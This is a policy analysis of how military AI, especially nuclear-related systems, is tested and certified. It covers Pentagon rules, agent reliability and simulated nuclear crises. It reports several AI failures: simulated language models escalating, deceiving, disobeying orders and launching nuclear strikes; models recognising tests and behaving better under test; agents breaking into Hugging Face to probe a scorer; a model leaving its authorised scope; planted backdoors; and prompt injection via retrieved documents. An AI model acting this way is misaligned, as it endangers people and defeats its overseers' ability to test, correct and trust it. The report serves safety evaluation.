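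*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares interpretability with the methods of nuclear treaty verification. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement and compare it with an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that interpretability does not yet give conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

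This is the opinion of two researchers at a US national laboratory, not an experimental result. Universal acceptance is also a higher standard than certification requires, since the Air Force Safety Center already relies on human judgement without requiring all experts to agree. But the researchers identify the right weakness in their comparison. Two inspectors using the same neutron detector should get the same reading, but nobody has yet established that two teams examining a large network would reach the same account of how it works.

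For now, interpretability is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If an inspector discovers that a launch classifier relies on a marking in the corner of the training images, ordinary tests can confirm it, and the developers have a specific fault to fix. But if the inspector finds nothing, the certifier still has very little evidence that the classifier is free of faults.

### Sabotage and training provenance

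A failed search for faults is even weaker evidence that none exist when someone may have hidden one on purpose. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that some faults can be planted in trained models so that no efficient method can find them. A check that must rule out sabotage, such as an NSCCA, therefore can't rely solely on examining the finished weights.

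The result concerns what is possible in general, so ordinary inspection may still catch a careless saboteur. A sound proof that the navigation network rejects every disagreement above 500 metres also still holds, regardless of who trained the network or why. Such a proof is realistic for this network, which has six inputs and 64 units, but the verifier would probably run out of time on a large one. No proof would cover harmful behaviour that the engineers hadn't thought to specify.

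Defenders of learning systems can reply that checkers can control how the weights are produced, as the Air Force already does with compilers, rather than start from the finished weights. Developers would record where every training file came from and who had handled it, and would protect that record so that nobody could alter a file unnoticed. No one could change the data or the training program alone. The checkers would then examine the data and repeat the training themselves.

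This is practical for the navigation network, because retraining 513 weights takes little computing and the Air Force would own all the flight recordings. These measures would make sabotage much harder but not impossible, because a corrupt insider could still tamper with a recording before it entered the protected store. The Air Force accepts a similar remaining risk with conventional software, and manages it by screening people and separating their duties.

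A launch classifier would be harder to protect. Some of its most valuable training data would be recordings of another country's missile launches, and that country decides what it launches and when. Careful documentation would show that nobody had altered the recordings since the satellite made them, but not that future launches would look the same.

Provenance is hardest to establish for a commercial model. The supplier may have trained it on an enormous amount of internet text, written by people nobody can identify or screen. Repeating the training would be extremely expensive, and the supplier may not agree to hand over the data. If the Air Force trained such a model further on its own carefully guarded files, it would have good records of only that last stage.

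## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

Testers can count a launch classifier's mistakes because each label is either right or wrong. A paragraph from a language model is harder to score, because someone has to judge whether it is right, misleading or incomplete. Agentic systems are harder still to test, because they take many steps and can make a mistake at any of them.

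Suppose an agent prepares a planning brief in 50 steps, such as choosing a source, reading it and noting what it found. Suppose also that it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and that any wrong step spoils the brief. (These numbers are invented.) If the errors are independent, the chance of a good brief is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

Agents catch some of their own mistakes, which improves the odds of completing a task correctly. But an uncaught mistake becomes part of the input to the next step, so the errors are not independent. Testing single steps is therefore not enough to determine the reliability of the whole chain.

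*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents affect established testing methods. Command and control is the work of directing military forces, and the Pentagon launched its Agent Network programme in June 2026 to bring agents into it. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

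| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that a sample can represent | It puts together new actions from the tools it has |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources while it runs |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification |
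| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Early variation affects every later step |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text that no specification covers |
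| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It can act too fast, and change too much, for one person to follow |

*Specifiability.* Testers cannot try every situation, so they sort situations into classes and test one or two from each. Suppose an agent recommends where to send military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before the main force goes into action, moving the unit that screens it. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and examine only the harmless one. If an agent also searches for its own information, a document it retrieves can contain text that the language model treats as an instruction, and checking the document's format won't catch this.

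*Stability.* An agent might maintain a naval task group's picture of nearby ships and aircraft from one watch to the next. It passes on its own earlier inferences along with the actual observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. Those inferences also affect what the agent does next, but they did not exist when it was tested, and nothing prompts a new test because the version number is the same. The US Air Force's nuclear rules might well treat this as a change, because they define software to include data files that affect what a weapon system does. If so, an agent with a lasting memory would no longer match its certified version once it saved its first note. Wiping the memory would fix that, but it would also remove the continuity between watches, which is a large part of the reason for using the agent.

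*Composability.* A planning system might assign supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each agent could return a valid plan, but the plans could assume different timetables, and testing any one agent alone would not reveal the conflict. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone. The experiment involved deliberate misuse rather than a command system, but it shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

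*Supervisability.* The agent that reassigns units will produce the most recommendations when the fighting is fastest, which is when officers have the least time to read them. Officers approve more recommendations both as a system becomes more reliable and as approval becomes a habit, so a high approval rate can't show whether they are checking the recommendations.

### Sound evidence and a weak argument

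Suppose military reviewers accept 990 of the 1,000 plans that an agent produces in exercises. Even if that count is accurate, an assurance case also needs an argument that the agent in the next crisis will resemble the agent in the exercises. Without that argument, the count does not support the conclusion that about 99 per cent of the agent's plans in the crisis will be acceptable.

Richard and colleagues find the main weakness in this argument, not in the evidence. The agent may have gained tools and memories since the exercises, and it may consult sources that the testers never saw. A programme could therefore meet every formal testing requirement without justifying any conclusion about the system in service. Distribution shift causes a similar problem for a classifier, but the classifier stays fixed while the world changes. An agent can also change itself and choose some of its input.

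The finding rests on reasoning about published methods. The study included interviews with a dozen specialists but no trials of fielded agents, and classified programmes may already address some of the gaps. The reasoning is most convincing for an agent's memory and its choice of sources, where the mismatch follows directly from the design. It is weaker for repeatability, since testers can run the same task many times and measure how much the results vary.

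The researchers think that testers could still support narrower claims if the methods mature, such as the claim that an agent is fit for a named role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already list the roads, speeds and weather their software can handle. A similar list for a military agent would be harder to write, because an adversary can deliberately create conditions that are not on it.

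Another claim concerns how an agent reaches its answer. Reviewers would examine the recorded steps as well as the final answer, since an agent can reach a sensible plan by using a forbidden source or an invented fact. Reading thousands of these records takes a long time, so some developers use another language model to judge them. In the first benchmark to compare such judges with expert annotations, none did well on every kind of task. In other experiments, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues sensibly conclude that model judges are better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certification.

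Executable constraints look more useful for nuclear systems. A separate program checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that breaks a written rule, much as the fixed 500-metre limit contained the navigation network's mistakes. This works only when there is an action to block, so a checker can stop an agent from sending a message to a missile crew but cannot easily stop it from writing a misleading paragraph for a general.

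Testers could also claim that an agent's behaviour varies between runs only within a measured range. They would measure that range by repeating a task with the same version, tools and starting memory, then watch for behaviour outside it once the agent was in service.

None of these claims covers whether human operators can supervise the system (supervisability), although public promises of human control assume that they can. Richard and colleagues identify the problem but do not assess possible solutions, because that would require experiments with human operators and a stable baseline for judging the operators' trust in the system.

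### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models behave when they play the leaders of countries. Its turn-based simulations had eight agents and no human oversight, and tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now of historical interest only. The agents could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models showed statistically significant escalation early in the simulations. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones, sometimes with little warning.

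Xu and colleagues tested twelve later models in 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. According to Fujimoto and Benz, these models took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. That result is the most relevant to certification, because the second US surety standard is meant to prevent a launch without direction from competent authority.

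Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more elaborate game around two fictional powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike.

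On each turn, both players simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ordered from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw the actions' descriptions but not their scores, which ranged from −95 to 1,000. Each player also announced an intended action, which could differ from the one it chose.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one player reached a score of 450, which Payne treats as the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. In 76 per cent, a player reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

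Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, but the game's accident rule, which sometimes escalated actions at random, raised it to all-out war. A few footnotes in Payne's paper mistakenly describe these two cases as GPT-5.2's own choices.

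*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a game, which allowed the researchers to collect much more data. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state either not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

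These questions have no correct answers, so the researchers reported how often each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The figure ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The average rate of nuclear recommendations was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States.

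The inconsistency matters more to a certifier than the averages. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in ten, a tester who asks five times has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing it. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses.

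### What the simulations can show about a fielded system

Payne's 95 per cent and the figure of under 2 per cent from Jensen and colleagues measure different things, so they need not conflict. Payne counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 48 per cent of such games would include nuclear use at least once.

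Payne's threshold also appears to include every action that scores 450 or more. A threat of a strategic strike scores 850, so it would count as nuclear use. In one game Claude chose this threat and gave as a reason that it stayed below actual nuclear use. The 95 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons.

The rules of the game also favour escalation. The player who takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain wins outright. Nuclear combat damages both sides' forces, but a player that always backs down will lose. One of the two leaders is also described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model that plays him recklessly is partly following that description.

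Payne replies to worries about priming that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the descriptions did not fully determine the models' behavior. It doesn't answer the objection about territory, because a rule can make all the players escalate more and still leave differences between them.

Neither study compared the models with humans, so neither can show that the models are more aggressive than officials would be in the same exercise. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that each deadline had its own scenario, which makes the effect of time pressure hard to isolate. Jensen and colleagues had far more data, but their multiple-choice format left out options a real adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information. When they added "None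 of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses.

Simulations like these are most useful for finding possible failures. One game in which a model disobeys an order is enough to show that it can. But the results can't establish how often a fielded system would fail, because that system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and officers could question its advice.

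The games can still help testers decide what to test. Testers who ran GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have judged it restrained, because they wouldn't have seen how it behaved under a deadline. A missile warning always comes with a deadline, so tests of decision support for nuclear crises should include short deadlines.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in use could be certified when it should not be. Developers train models on many tasks that resemble tests, so a model could have learned to be more careful with such prompts without any hidden plan to deceive its testers.

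*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. Both models and people spotted tests more accurately when the task involved an agent. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the rate may well be higher now.

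The damage to a test is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the test cases and makes no mistakes on those. On the rest it fails with probability $p$, the same as in real use. The failure rate that testers observe is then

$$(1-r)\,p.$$

If $r$ is 0.9, a run of 30,000 trials without a failure contains only about 3,000 informative ones, so it supports a limit of one failure in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000. If $r$ is 1, the run gives no information about $p$. Testers don't know $r$, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

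A model may also target the test itself. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building the test from recorded everyday traffic. That would work for routine intelligence summaries, but it is very difficult to make a simulated nuclear attack look like everyday traffic. No country has ever suffered a mass attack with nuclear missiles, so every past warning of one was false. A model trained on that history would have good reason to infer that a new warning may be a test, and it might infer the same during a real attack.

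### The release that OpenAI shelved

Testing sometimes stops a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

This is evidence in favour of present methods. Before the public release, the tests found a serious failure to stay within an authorised scope, and the company held the model back despite strong commercial reasons to release it. Staying within scope is close to the NSCCA requirement that a system perform authorised functions "and nothing else".

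The case is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if it passes such tests. A certifier would need to know how often the tests miss this kind of fault, and one success does not show that. Occasional faults are easy to miss. A model that leaves its authorised scope once in 100 runs, on average, has a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 runs without doing so. OpenAI also tested its own product and made its own decision about the result, which the US Air Force's independence rules would not allow for an NSCCA.

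### Certifying a model that will soon be replaced

The US Air Force certifies nuclear software one release at a time and forbids continuous delivery for nuclear critical software. Commercial language models change too fast for this process. Payne tested GPT-5.2, as did Jensen and colleagues, and that model was already several releases old when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Yet the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of public release.

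Test results for an old model are weak evidence of how its replacement will behave. Richard and colleagues cite research in which many leading models broke rules under pressure, and newer generations were not reliably safer. When programmers change ordinary software, testers can concentrate on the parts that interact with the new code, but a newly trained model may behave differently in any situation, and its developers cannot list the differences.

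Testing each version from the beginning is possible but takes a lot of expert time. Under the zero-failure bound, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A computer might produce 3,000 intelligence briefs overnight, but an expert who spent ten minutes checking each one would need 500 hours. Those hours would cover only one version in one role, and the target is far less strict than the limits on weapon hardware.

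The Air Force could instead freeze one version of a language model and keep it in service for years, as it does with other software, if it held the weights and ran the model on its own computers. It would give up later improvements, including safety improvements, and adversaries would have years to look for weaknesses in the same model. For work close to a nuclear decision, an old model with known faults is probably still better than a new one with unknown faults. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can change or withdraw it, so the choice would not be entirely the Air Force's.

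An agent can change even when its model is frozen, because it may still gain memories, documents and tools. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of the whole system as certified, running a sample of live inputs through it and comparing the results with those of the system in service. A large enough difference would reopen the certification, even if nobody had declared a change. They also suggest giving test evidence an expiry date.

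Nobody has yet established how large a difference should trigger a new review, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. For nuclear warning and decision support, the live inputs would also come almost entirely from peacetime, so the two copies could agree for years and still give different advice when a war began.

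## What must military AI pass before it is fielded, and who answers for it?

The US Air Force's nuclear software rules do not cover missile warning, intelligence analysis or advice to commanders. An AI system used for any of these has to meet only the Pentagon's general rules for new military technology. Engineers test the system during development, and military testers then try it with real users in realistic conditions. A security official decides whether it may run on military networks. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding.

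These rules fit the launch classifier fairly well because it has frozen weights and only two possible answers. They are a much worse fit for a language model that summarises intelligence for the same warning centre.

### Developmental testing

Developmental testing shows engineers whether a design meets its requirements while they can still change it cheaply. They might count how many recorded launches the classifier detects, then run it on the computers the warning centre will use. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering must approve the test strategy for some of the largest programmes. For other programmes the office oversees, the under secretary only advises the official who decides whether the programme goes ahead.

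The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and added a guidebook on autonomous systems in September (Department of Defense, 2025). In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the department's office for developmental testing describes the methods for testing AI as "still emerging" and concedes that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

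### Operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out the main rules for the next stage. It was probably still in force in March 2026, when the department's operational test office still listed it with the related testing manuals on its web page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. The manual binds every part of the department and covers missile defence and highly secret programmes as well as ordinary purchases.

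The Pentagon divides the data for a learning system into four sets. Developers train the classifier on the first and tune its settings on the second. They share the third with the testers, so both sides measure the finished classifier in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves. It may not contain any image from the other three and must include inputs unlike the training data.

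Keeping the fourth set secret stops developers from training the classifier to pass the test, much as an NSCCA team hides its procedures. The set may include synthetic images, but these can't replace recordings of a mass nuclear attack, which don't exist.

The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all the classifier's judgements that are correct, recall is the share of real launches it detects, and precision is the share of its alarms that are genuine. These can differ widely when events are rare. The warning system in the earlier example, with one false alarm per million judgements, had about 99.9999 per cent accuracy and perfect recall, but only about 0.02 per cent precision. The Pentagon leaves acceptable performance to be defined in each programme's requirements, and the manual contains nothing like the one-in-a-billion limit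 on accidental detonation.

Some of its requirements suit learning systems better than the nuclear software rules do. Testers must attack the system by corrupting its data and crafting inputs to deceive it. They must also examine whether operators can predict the system's behaviour and notice when it does something unexpected. The program manager must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and decide in advance which changes after fielding will require more testing. Testers also support monitoring in service, so that operators can return to an earlier version if performance drops.

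At the end, the testers judge whether the system is effective, suitable for its users and able to survive attack, but their report does not certify it. The manual's only instruction on certification makes the program manager responsible for completing whichever certifications the system needs. For a network inside a nuclear weapon, these would include nuclear certification, so this instruction links the two sets of rules. But the Pentagon does not explain in the manual how an NSCCA team should use the operational testers' evidence, or what the testers should do with the NSCCA team's findings.

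The manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and generative AI includes every language model. The Pentagon said it would extend the manual once test procedures for these systems matured. That was defensible in December 2024, since the alternative was to issue procedures that nobody had shown to work. But the detailed rules leave out the kind of AI that the Pentagon has since been most eager to adopt.

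A language model is still subject to operational testing, because the parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers military systems and services in general. But testers who relied on it would have to work out for themselves how to test a summary or a chain of agents. For programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list, its director of operational test and evaluation can also approve exceptions to the parts of the manual that do apply.

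### Security authorisation

Before a system runs on a military network, an authorising official must accept the remaining cybersecurity risk. Operational tests inform that decision. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity tests with representative users in a representative environment. Those users and that environment may include the help desk, network administrators and any other system that exchanges data with the one being tested.

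Authorisation deals with whether an intruder could steal from the system, disable it or alter it, but gives little assurance about the system's answers. A classifier on a secure network can still mistake sunlight on clouds for a missile plume, and an agent protected from intruders can still act on a misleading sentence in a document it was allowed to read.

A newer instruction covers AI that writes software. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). Its main requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, are that teams treat AI-generated code as unverified, review it about as rigorously as code that people write, have a person approve any AI-generated change to a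 safety-critical function, and record which models and versions they used.

AI could also affect nuclear systems by writing their software, and this use is probably easier to check. If a language model wrote the program that carries a bomber crew's consent to the bomb, it would still be ordinary source code, which an NSCCA team could check in the usual way.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

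The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve many such weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These weapons need a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

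At the second review, officials must confirm that testers tried the weapon in realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its data and surroundings. They must also confirm that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define an appropriate level. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the previous version.

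Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

The directive has no separate rule for nuclear weapons either. A ballistic missile that flies to coordinates chosen by planners would presumably count as semi-autonomous, even with the navigation network on board. A nuclear-armed drone that picked its own target would need the full review. The launch classifier isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that treated the directive as the Pentagon's existing standard for AI may be right about conventional weapons, but the directive can't be the standard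 for nuclear warning or advice to a president.

The table shows how the main rules would apply to five systems, assuming the Pentagon acquires each in the usual way. All five would also need security authorisation.

| System | AI operational-testing manual | Senior review under 3000.09 | Air Force nuclear software rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack drone that selects its own targets with a trained classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
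| Navigation network in a nuclear missile | Yes | No, because people select the target | Yes |
| Launch classifier in a warning centre | Yes | No | No |
| Language model that summarises intelligence | No | No | No |
| Agent that drafts options for a commander | No | No | No |

Even where the directive and the nuclear rules both apply, they are in tension. The Pentagon wants testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms, so that they can correct bad behaviour as soon as it appears. But the Air Force certifies nuclear software one release at a time. Engineers could meet both demands by retraining an algorithm in a day and then waiting months for a new certificate, but the quick retraining would be of little use.

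The two regimes also set different standards for failure. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. That is reasonable for a battlefield drone, which has to be able to fire to protect anyone. The nuclear surety standards call for positive measures to prevent an unauthorised or accidental launch.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate requirements for verification, validation and testing.

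It is unclear how often officials have used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it since its creation in 2012. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual weapons. Some experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision's flowchart and working group had turned a vague process into one that a programme could follow, without major new limits. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, similarly argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. It is plausible that existing rules would be enough for conventional weapons if the Pentagon enforced them, but stricter enforcement wouldn't help with a system that the rules leave out.

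### Pressure to field faster

Congress created the operational test office to be independent of the officials who buy weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A smaller office can still sign test plans, but it has fewer people to check them for flaws.

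The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy followed in January 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes its two most important provisions for testers. The Pentagon is to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute.

That power could extend to the strictest rules for nuclear software. Federal law requires operational testing for major weapons programmes, but the AI manual and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, like the rules the board exists to remove. The nuclear surety standards, which contain those software rules, are also department policy, at least in their published form. There is no public sign that anyone has proposed using the board on nuclear certification, and doing so would be extraordinary.

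Agent Network, the programme to bring agents into command and control, is one of the strategy's "pace-setting projects". The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for these projects' first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and has not commented on the projects' status.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The president also rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, which included a rule on nuclear decisions.

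Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it can evaluate it. They note that the number of frontier AI suppliers with access to the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May 2026, but evaluation staff and facilities did not grow to match. They also criticise NSPM-11 for making assurance one of its four pillars without making any office responsible for assurance or directing any money to it.

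This last criticism is partly unfair. The White House gave the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also ordered a joint strategy for managing AI risks and a plan that should include a test range. But the published text doesn't make anyone responsible for running the evaluations or refusing a model that does badly, and both the range and research on reliability depend on funding from Congress. The test methods may never become public, since officials are to publish them only "where appropriate". A classified annex may fill some of these gaps.

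A rough calculation supports the complaint about capacity. In an earlier example, experts needed 500 hours to check 3,000 intelligence briefs, which is only enough to support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for one model in one role. Three or four experts could do that within a 30-day deadline. But if eight suppliers each released a model in the same month, and the Pentagon wanted to use every model in ten roles (an invented number), the work would take 40,000 hours, or a month for about 250 experts. The deadline is feasible for a few chosen uses, but much less so for broad adoption.

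The case for speed is strongest where people are already under attack. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo requires a signed explanation for any rejected request. It also requires each service to use other services' existing test results to speed up its own approvals, and officials to grant interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

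This makes sense for a base that drones might hit next week. An imperfect jammer could save lives there, and its failures would mostly affect that base. A new classifier for nuclear warning offers no comparable gain, because satellites and radars already provide warning, while a single error could contribute to a nuclear war. Kane and Chaudhry add that skipping evaluation can slow adoption, since officers who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

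Another concern is whether testing will be independent. At the end of September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The same organisation would then judge whether a weapon worked and put it into service. The Air Force demands much more independence for an NSCCA. The new arrangement is still taking shape. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Project Agincourt's leaders were setting those deadlines in early December.

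### What Congress has required and proposed

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The Pentagon must also notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. Legislators can then object, but the decision on a waiver stays with the Pentagon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, completed in June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the existing senior review into law and define what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same draft, the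 committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

Its nuclear clause would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Under the committee's wording, a language model could apparently still help choose targets, draft the options and summarise the warning that led a president to consider them. Neither the clause nor the Air Force's rules, which protect the signals that follow the decision, set a standard for the information that comes before it.

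None of this was law in mid-November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. Legislators were also arguing about total defence spending and Iran. The bill will lapse if they do not finish it before this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they might well revive it because much of the AI text came from Democratic senators.

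### Britain, NATO and the other nuclear states

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They apply to AI across defence, so they cover a language model that summarises intelligence. Senior officers in each major part of the ministry answer for responsible use. Project teams have to assess ethical as well as technical risks and refer serious ones to a higher level.

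British safety practice is also more explicit about the need to argue that a system is safe. The ministry's general safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, calls for a safety case, an assurance case whose top claim is that a system is safe for a given use. A reviewer can then ask why a set of test results should apply to the next crisis. The Pentagon's AI manual calls for testers to develop a "rationale" for how a system performs but does not prescribe an assurance case. The British approach seems better suited to a language model, though its value depends on reviewers being willing to reject a weak argument. JSP 936 does not set out a certification procedure for nuclear weapons.

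NATO has less authority, since its standards generally bind a member only when that member adopts them. In 2021, its members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability, traceability and governability. NATO set up a review board in 2022, which began work on a certification standard based on those principles. Its revised 2024 strategy called for shared testing arrangements.

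France created a defence AI agency in 2024. The country's weapons procurement agency tests and approves equipment before the forces receive it. An ethics committee at the defence ministry had earlier opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted some autonomy in others. China told United Nations talks in 2022 that unacceptable autonomous weapons include those that keep learning in use and develop beyond human expectations. Russia presented its own concept for weapons with AI that year and has opposed new binding rules. These positions give little detail on the evidence French, Chinese or Russian testers would demand before approving a learning system, and even less on nuclear uses.

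### Who answers for a failure

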